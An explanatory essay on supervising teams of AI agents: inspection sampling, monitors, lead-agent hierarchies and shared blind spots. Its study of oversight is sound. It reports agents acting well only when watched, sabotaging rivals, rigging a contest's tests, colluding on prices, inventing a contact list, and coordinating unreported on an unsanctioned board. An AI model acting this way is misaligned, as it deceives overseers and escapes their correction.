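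Inspecting actions one by one can also miss harm that comes from their combination. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. In the GTG-1002 incident, Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone had deliberately divided harmful tasks among several agents. The retailer's engineer can reduce this problem by sampling whole orders instead of single actions, which would show when an agent had split one claim into several payments.

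### If the agents suspect an inspection

The calculations assume that the inspected actions are like the others. This assumption fails if an agent can tell that someone is looking and becomes more careful. Suppose the engineer inspects by joining an agent's session while it works, and every agent notices and behaves perfectly until the engineer leaves. Ten shifts produce 1,600 clean inspections, which seem to show that less than 0.2 percent of actions are harmful. The true rate among uninspected actions is still 0.5 percent. More inspections of this kind would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong number.

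Sampling is safer when the engineer picks the sample after the agents have acted, from records the agents can't change, because an agent then can't know which actions the engineer will read. Expecting some inspections may also lead it to behave better everywhere. The engineer should still vary what they check, because agents that keep notes may learn that nobody ever reads address corrections.

Planted cases, such as a false duplicate claim, have to look real for the same reason. If every planted claim comes from a customer who joined yesterday, good results on planted claims may be weak evidence of how real ones are handled.

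### Inspections and after-action reviews

Soldiers who expect an inspection on Friday clean their equipment on Thursday night, so the inspection mostly shows what the unit can do when it prepares. Commanders therefore also inspect without warning. Surprise inspections deter soldiers from neglecting their duties, because they don't want to be punished or embarrassed. An overseer can't count on inspections to deter agents and has to rely on what the inspections uncover.

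Armies also use after-action reviews to learn from what they uncover. After an exercise or battle, participants discuss what was supposed to happen, what happened, why the two differed, and what to do next time. Henshaw, a former director of military leadership at West Point, recommends reviewing successes as well as failures. This makes sense for agents too, because a shift may have gone well by luck.

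There is good evidence that such reviews help people. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples with 2,136 participants. They counted something as a debrief only if it met four conditions:

- The participants work out lessons for themselves instead of just receiving feedback.
- The purpose is to improve, not to judge or punish.
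- The discussion is about specific events.
- The information comes from more than one source.

On average, debriefs improved performance by about 25 percent over a control group. The standardized difference was 0.67, meaning the average person with a debrief did better than roughly three quarters of those without one. The benefit was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulations and real work. It may be somewhat exaggerated, since only two of the 31 studies were unpublished and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. In some studies, participants rated their own performance, which may also have inflated the results.

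The 25 percent result is about people and should not be expected from agents. An agent that starts each session with no memory learns nothing from a review unless someone changes its instructions, tools or permissions. The engineer does most of the learning. Under Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's definition, an engineer who reflects alone is not holding a debrief, but an objective record, such as the bank's list of payments, counts as the second source that a debrief requires.

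Suppose the engineer's sample includes an agent that deleted the address for a parcel that hadn't shipped. The agents were supposed to delete only old addresses. The engineer finds that they judged age by the date of the order, and this customer had ordered a sofa four months ago. The engineer can search the records for every other deletion with the same cause, restore those addresses from a backup if there is one, and have the software refuse to delete any address before delivery. Because the engineer found the cause instead of just concluding that the agent should be more careful, inspecting one action has led to a correction for all 50 agents.

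### Harm that is already done

A review on Friday can't take back an email that revealed someone's address on Monday. For harm like this, checking a sample can only help prevent later cases. Even that may take a few shifts, because the sample has a 57 percent chance of catching at least one of eight such cases.

Sampling can't replace limits on what agents may do, because it measures only how likely a failure is. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into that likelihood and the damage a failure could do. Anthropic finds that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. For example, a year of excellent samples isn't enough reason to let agents delete backups, because the samples don't show how much damage one wrong deletion would do.

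### Tests that pass and work that fails

A check can also pass while the work fails its purpose. Carlini warns that the checks have to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. Near the end of his project, new features often broke old ones until he added stricter automatic tests. The finished compiler passed 99 percent of most standard test suites. But the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from an established compiler with all its optimizations turned off, and it used that other compiler for one step in starting Linux. Carlini adds that people who see tests pass easily assume the job is done, though it rarely is.

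The September proof of Fermat's theorem has a similar weakness. The proof is valid, but about two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and Anthropic published it without comments. When Lean and its library moved to a newer version, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. Buzzard doesn't think Anthropic's proof makes his own project unnecessary. His project aims to give people a document in which they can explore the modern proof, and to add basic objects from number theory to Lean's library. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but experts will have to judge over time whether people can read and maintain it.

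The retailer's engineer can look for this gap by comparing the results of a passed check with the check's purpose. For example, if every refund matches the bank's record but complaints have doubled, the agents may be rejecting valid claims, which a search for duplicate payments would not detect.

### When checking costs as much as doing

For some work, checking the result takes nearly as long as producing it. Suppose the retailer suspects a courier company of lying about damaged parcels, and an agent reads 300 emails and photos before concluding that the courier is honest. To be sure, the engineer has to read most of the same material. If the investigation would take a person three hours and the check takes two and a half, the agent saves half an hour. The engineer can check three such investigations in a shift, however many agents are running.

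The engineer could check only a sample of the investigations, but that makes sense only if the retailer can accept mistakes in the others. Alternatively, the agent could make its work easier to check by linking each claim in its report to the email that supports it, so the engineer has to open only ten emails. This would expose an invented quotation, but not an eleventh email that the agent left out because it contradicted its conclusion. The engineer would therefore also need to open a few of the emails that the report doesn't mention.

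Formalization is the extreme form of this approach. The agents generated about six billion tokens, or fragments of text, to turn a proof that took experts months to verify into one that a computer can check in an afternoon. The agents had plenty of time for this extra work, and it saved scarce human time. But it was possible only because mathematicians had spent years building a language precise enough to express the theorem, and no such language exists for questions like whether a courier is honest.

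## Agents that supervise other agents

When checking the agents' work takes more time than one person has, other agents can do some of the checking. Armies solved the same problem by having a general supervise a few commanders, who each supervise a few more, and so on down to the squad. Davenport thinks a human can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, but that limit would matter much less if agents could supervise other agents.

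### A chain of command and a staff

In a chain of command, each person takes orders from one superior and directs a handful of subordinates. The number of levels depends on the span of control, which is the number of subordinates each superior directs. If the span is s, the first level below the commander has s people, the second has s², and level L has sᴸ. A force with N people at the bottom therefore needs the smallest L for which sᴸ is at least N.

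With a span of five, a force of 1,000 subordinates needs five levels, because four levels hold only 5⁴, or 625. With a span of ten, it needs only three, because 10³ is 1,000. At this span, increasing the force tenfold to 10,000 adds just one level, and the person at the top still has ten direct subordinates.

A commander also has staff officers, who collect reports, work out plans and check, for example, that there is enough fuel for an attack. They advise the commander and write orders in the commander's name, but don't lead the fighting units. Staff officers at different headquarters talk to one another, so news can reach the top even if a commander in between doesn't pass it on.

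Armies also separate inspection from command. A battalion commander whose promotion depends on the battalion's performance has a reason to report good news. During the Vietnam War, American commanders treated the number of enemy dead as a measure of success, and many units reported more bodies than they had counted. An inspector from outside the unit has less to gain from a flattering report. The inspector shouldn't give the unit orders, because the next inspection would then cover the inspector's own decisions. In the U.S. Army, inspectors general answer to a senior commander but don't command the units they examine, and soldiers can complain to one without going through their own officers.

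### Lead agents and monitors

AI agents can have a similar division of labor, in which lead agents direct helpers, while monitors inspect the work but don't assign it. For example, Claude Code has offered "agent teams" since early 2026. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how the lead agent in such a team assigns research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel.

There are good reasons to keep the lead and monitor roles separate, even though agents aren't seeking promotion. A lead agent told to clear the day's refund claims is badly placed to judge whether a claim was cleared correctly, because the plan it worked from may have caused the mistake. A monitor can start from the bank's record instead. A monitor that also acts can cause damage itself, as when the one at the healthcare practice repeatedly "repaired" a job that was running normally.

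In an August 2026 Anthropic experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, but a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. The group's advantage came from being able to choose where to search, since roughly half of its flaws were outside the areas assigned to the lone agents, and the two methods were about equally efficient within those areas.

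Agents can be good at checking other agents' work when they have something to test. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote research papers and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code behind them. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents also publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Reviewers could run code to check nearly every result in the study, but they would have no equivalent test for whether a polite email to a customer is misleading.

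### Does oversight pass down the chain?

The case for using lead agents seems simple:

1. One person can oversee a few lead agents.
2. Each lead agent can oversee its helpers.

Conclusion: one person can oversee all the helpers.

The first premise is plausible. If the retailer's 50 agents work in groups of ten under five lead agents, the engineer has five direct subordinates and 96 minutes of the shift for each. But the conclusion needs a third premise, that a person who oversees a lead agent also oversees the helpers under it. Some relationships, such as being taller than someone, pass along a chain like this, but others don't. If Ann knows Bob and Bob knows Cara, Ann may never have heard of Cara.

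The engineer can easily stop a helper through the lead agent, or use software to halt all 50 at once without it. But the engineer knows only what the lead agent notices and reports about each helper. The engineer's priorities can also get lost when the lead agent delegates work. The engineer wrote that a late payment is better than a wrong one, but a helper may receive only the instruction "clear these 40 claims by noon".

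An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown from the people in charge of it. Agents that are each corrigible can be incorrigible as a group, according to work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond cited by the Cooperative AI Foundation. An engineer who has tested the stop button on each agent separately should therefore test it again on the whole team while the agents are passing work to one another.

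Armies have never relied on the third premise alone. An officer who hides a massacre from headquarters can go to prison, and staffs and inspectors provide independent checks in case that threat isn't enough. A lead agent can't be imprisoned, so independent checks matter more. A human can oversee a chain of agents only as far down as the reports are good and the human has some way to check them.

### What gets lost between layers

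Suppose each lead agent learns of 90 percent of the problems among its helpers and reports 90 percent of those to the engineer. The engineer then hears about 81 percent of the problems (0.9 × 0.9). Of the eight harmful actions in a shift, the engineer never hears about one or two, even though each step loses only 10 percent.

With more levels, the losses grow. The table shows what happens with 1,000 helpers if each report still passes on 90 percent:

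| Span of control | Levels of agents | Lead agents needed | Problems that reach the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 250 | 59% |
| 10 | 3 | 110 | 73% |
| 32 | 2 | 32 | 81% |

A thousand agents do harm about 160 times a shift, so with a span of five the engineer would miss about 65 of those cases. Wide spans seem better by this measure, though a lead agent with 32 helpers may well notice a smaller share of their problems than one with five. Improving the reports would help more than changing the shape of the hierarchy. If 99 percent of cases got through at each level, the engineer would hear of 95 percent even with five levels.

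Reports can also add errors. Richard and colleagues warn that an error can seem more credible each time an agent relays it. For example, a helper writes that a courier has "probably" delivered a parcel, the lead agent reports that the courier delivered it, and the engineer reads that the case is closed. Richard and colleagues add that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

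In 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public project in which agents work together and talk in a group chat, were organizing an event. One of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. *Why we need a machine sociology #4* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes the project's team as saying that every other agent accepted that the list existed and that the group wasted more than eight hours. Models have improved a lot since then, but an agent still has to decide whether to check what another agent tells it.

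Anthropic tested that kind of judgment in August. One agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only the partly overlapping reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could work this out from contradictions in the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at around 85 percent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. A lead agent depends on its helpers in much the same way, so it should have a strong model even if the helpers don't. It also needs overlapping reports, because it can't catch a contradiction if only one helper looks at each case.

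In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents missed important facts even though the agents were honest. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted for one. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and those separate facts together favored the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

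These groups had no lead agent, so we can't tell from the result how well one would have done. But the single agent's success suggests that helpers should send a lead agent their evidence as well as their conclusions. If nine helpers report a normal morning and the tenth has seen a customer complain about a leaked address, the lead agent should see the complaint itself, not a summary that lists all ten groups of orders as on schedule.

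Lead agents may also remove checks that nobody knew were there. Richard and colleagues imagine a military system in which one agent plans supplies, another plans a strike and a third plans where to gather intelligence, while a lead agent combines the results. Each plan is sound, but the plans assume different timetables. Human staff officers would probably have noticed this while coordinating the plans with one another. When the lead agent takes over the coordination, it removes the conversations that served as a check.

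### Does a lead agent help?

Groups without a leader have their own problems. *CollabSim* (2026), a set of controlled experiments on collaboration, includes a game in which agents make and trade shapes. It reports that in one run with ten agents, an agent gave up on trading as the deadline approached and made five types of shape by itself, and the group gradually split into separate producers.

Appointing a leader may not fix this. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. Some groups were only told to form teams, some got a list of roles, and some got a "CEO" that all the other agents had to take assignments from. The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and worlds that didn't run at human speed.

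The choice of model made much more difference to how the agents worked together. In the groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the main version, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by having each agent keep to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. An overseer who sees few conflicts therefore can't conclude that the agents are cooperating, since they may just be working on separate files.

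A different structure can still improve results considerably. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, propose a field called Agent Management Science, which would apply research on human organizations to agents. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of the hardest problems from a set of research-level mathematics questions and organized the agents in three ways:

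| Organization | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% |
| A team of four | 57% |
| Phases, with a team to check promising answers | 78% |

Groups of agents tend to settle early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin". The phased organization has agents explore alternatives first, and then a separate team checks each promising answer. It solved 18 of the 23 problems without using a better model, compared with 8 for the independent agents.

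A second test, called ProgramLab, compared ten agents working as one group with the same ten split into separate teams. Choosing the better structure improved results by up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task. Management researchers call this contingency theory, which holds that no single way of organizing is best for everything.

Small gains like these call for caution. Richard and colleagues cite a finding by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy that seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Ten extra problems out of 23 is hard to dismiss as luck, but "up to 13 points" is the best case. More importantly for an overseer, both tests measured how much the agents got right, not how well a human could follow what they were doing. A structure could make agents more accurate but harder to follow.

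Sometimes the best structure has no layers. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) compares ways of organizing agents in a simulation that includes the overhead of bringing another agent up to date. Hierarchies, committees and assembly lines did badly when the overhead of handoffs outweighed the benefits. A single expert agent remained competitive because it didn't have to brief other agents, and groups did best when they shared a common memory or changed their structure to suit the task. The ranking depends on the overhead the researchers built into the simulation, so it may not hold for real agents. But the title of a study by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, suggests a similar conclusion. If one agent can do a job that now takes a lead and ten helpers, the engineer has only one record to read and doesn't have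 to rely on reports passed between agents.

The thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed only one lead agent for 999 helpers because a proof checker inspected their work. The retailer has no equally good way to check emails.

### When the agents fight or collude

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) names three ways a group of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can collude when their overseer wants them to stay independent. Anthropic's experiments produced all three failures.

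To study conflict, Anthropic put three copies of a model to work on the same program for four hours. Each was told to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent usually won by force or the fight never ended.

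Armies try to prevent this with unity of command, a rule that each soldier answers to only one superior. The retailer's five lead agents could easily break that rule. If one tells its helpers to hold doubtful refunds and another tells its helpers to close every complaint by tonight, both groups will be changing the same customer orders for opposite reasons. The engineer can avoid this by assigning each customer order to one lead agent, or by writing down which instruction takes priority.

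A truce between agents can also cause problems for the overseer. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which programming language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust tried to pick tests that looked neutral but would favor it. It won, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

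Collusion also weakens the safeguard of using agents with competing interests to keep one another honest. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same price, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents could talk in private, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel between them, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. They didn't need a secret plan, because copies of a model that see the same facts can each work out what the others will do.

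### One blind spot, many copies

Copies of a model behave alike even in trivial matters. In one early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that had to share a system with limited capacity all chose to request access up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

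The habit is more dangerous when copies of the model are supposed to check one another. Suppose a customer asks where a gift is, and a helper replies with the courier's photo of the parcel on the doorstep. The photo shows the house number, but the model doesn't treat photos as address information, so the lead agent approves the reply and a monitor running the same model finds nothing wrong. The engineer sees three passed checks, but they provide little more assurance than one because the same model made them all.

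A calculation shows how much this matters. Say a monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions and the engineer adds more monitors. The share that all of them miss depends on how many of their mistakes they have in common:

| Monitors | No shared blind spot | Half the misses are shared | All misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

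In the middle column, all copies have the same blind spot, which covers 5 percent of harmful actions, so adding copies can't bring the miss rate below 5 percent. Each new monitor also adds false alarms, so a second copy can take up the engineer's time without catching anything new.

The 81 percent from the previous calculation assumed that the two reports fail independently. If a lead agent and its helpers overlook exactly the same things, the lead agent passes on everything the helpers report, and 90 percent of problems reach the engineer. But the missing 10 percent are then the same kinds of problem every day, whereas with independent failures the engineer would eventually hear about the doorstep photos.

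Giving each copy different information can break up the uniformity to some extent. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose where to send a job. A group could complete eight jobs if at least six requests went to option A and at least two to option B. The researchers ran 24 groups of a model called Sol in each of two conditions:

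- When all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions, 17 groups sent everything to A and completed six jobs. The other seven groups swung almost entirely the other way and completed two to four. No group completed all eight.
- When each agent in a group saw a different number, nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs, although the overall share of requests to A hardly changed.

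A number in the instructions was enough to make copies act differently, but 15 of the 24 groups still fell short. The agents also faced a choice where any mixture in the right proportions would work. Such a number won't help a monitor realize that a photo can reveal an address.

### Monitors that run a different model

A better way to avoid shared blind spots is to run monitors on a different model from the agents they review. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that this is usually done already, and recommends choosing monitors from a different model family, which is less common. It reasons that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in some situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to do so too.

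The argument is strong, but the Foundation doesn't measure how many more problems such a monitor would catch. Lattimer and colleagues note that agents on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes, and models from two companies may be fairly similar because they learned from much of the same text. The AI Village also shows that a monitor must check the evidence directly. A monitor from any company will accept an invented contact list, as the other agents did, if it reads only the lead agent's summary.

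The retailer can measure the benefit for its own work. Suppose two monitors each catch 18 out of 20 planted problems. Together they catch all 20 if they miss different problems, but only 18 if they miss the same two. The engineer should therefore choose a second monitor whose mistakes overlap least with the first one's, even if another monitor scores slightly higher.

### A direct line from helpers to the human

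Soldiers can go to an inspector general without their officer's permission, and helpers could have a similar way to reach the engineer. This direct channel would remove one of the two reports in the chain, so in the example, up to 90 percent of problems could reach the engineer instead of 81 percent. The limit is 90 percent because a helper can't report a problem it hasn't noticed.

Some evidence suggests that agents would use such a line. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, Anthropic's quarreling agents cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. But they often did so only after a period of sabotage, and the least cooperative models rarely reached that point.

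There is also evidence against relying on agents to report or stop each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the unsanctioned message board coordinated for days in July 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation knows of no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it. According to the Foundation, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a lead agent taught them to defer to other agents. If so, training agents to be good helpers may also make them less likely to report wrongdoing, since they would have to bypass the agent they have learned to obey.

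A direct line from the helpers to the engineer is easy to set up, so the engineer should have one, with a short list of what helpers should report on it. But silence on the line is weak evidence that all is well. The engineer can test whether helpers use the line by having a lead agent in a test environment give a helper a plainly improper instruction, such as to refund a purchase twice, and seeing whether the helper reports it.

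### Visits below the lead agents

Good commanders visit units, look at the equipment and talk to soldiers several ranks below them, partly to find out whether the reports they get are true. The engineer can do the same by reading some of the helpers' records directly.

The engineer has time to check one helper from each lead agent's group every shift. Picking each helper at random and reading five of its external actions, at two minutes per action, takes 50 minutes for five groups. Ten shifts provide enough time to check every helper once. These checks let the engineer compare what happened with what the lead agent reported, though 25 actions are far too few to estimate how often the agents do harm. If a helper spent the morning struggling with an unreliable address database and the lead agent reported a normal morning, the engineer has reason to doubt that lead agent's other reports.

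The main reason to have a person do this is that people make different mistakes from models. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on human-AI groups, recommends combining the judgments of people and AI systems only when their errors differ. When they do, it notes, the two together have made better diagnoses than either alone. For example, a person who has received parcels may see at once that the doorstep photo reveals the address, even though three copies of a capable model missed it.

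This supports visits in principle, but diagnosing a patient isn't the same as reviewing an agent's work, and the human professional testers let most of the dangerous commands through. The engineer should read the helpers' records before the lead agent's report, to avoid anchoring on the report.

To check the whole chain at once, the engineer can plant 30 realistic problems among the helpers' cases over a few weeks and count how many reach the top. If the helpers report 90 percent of them and the lead agent passes on 90 percent of those reports, about 24 should arrive. If only 15 do, the engineer can check the helpers' records to see whether they missed the other 15 or reported them to a lead agent that didn't pass them on. The engineer would need better helpers or a different monitor in the first case, and a new lead agent or a way for helpers to report directly to the engineer in the second.
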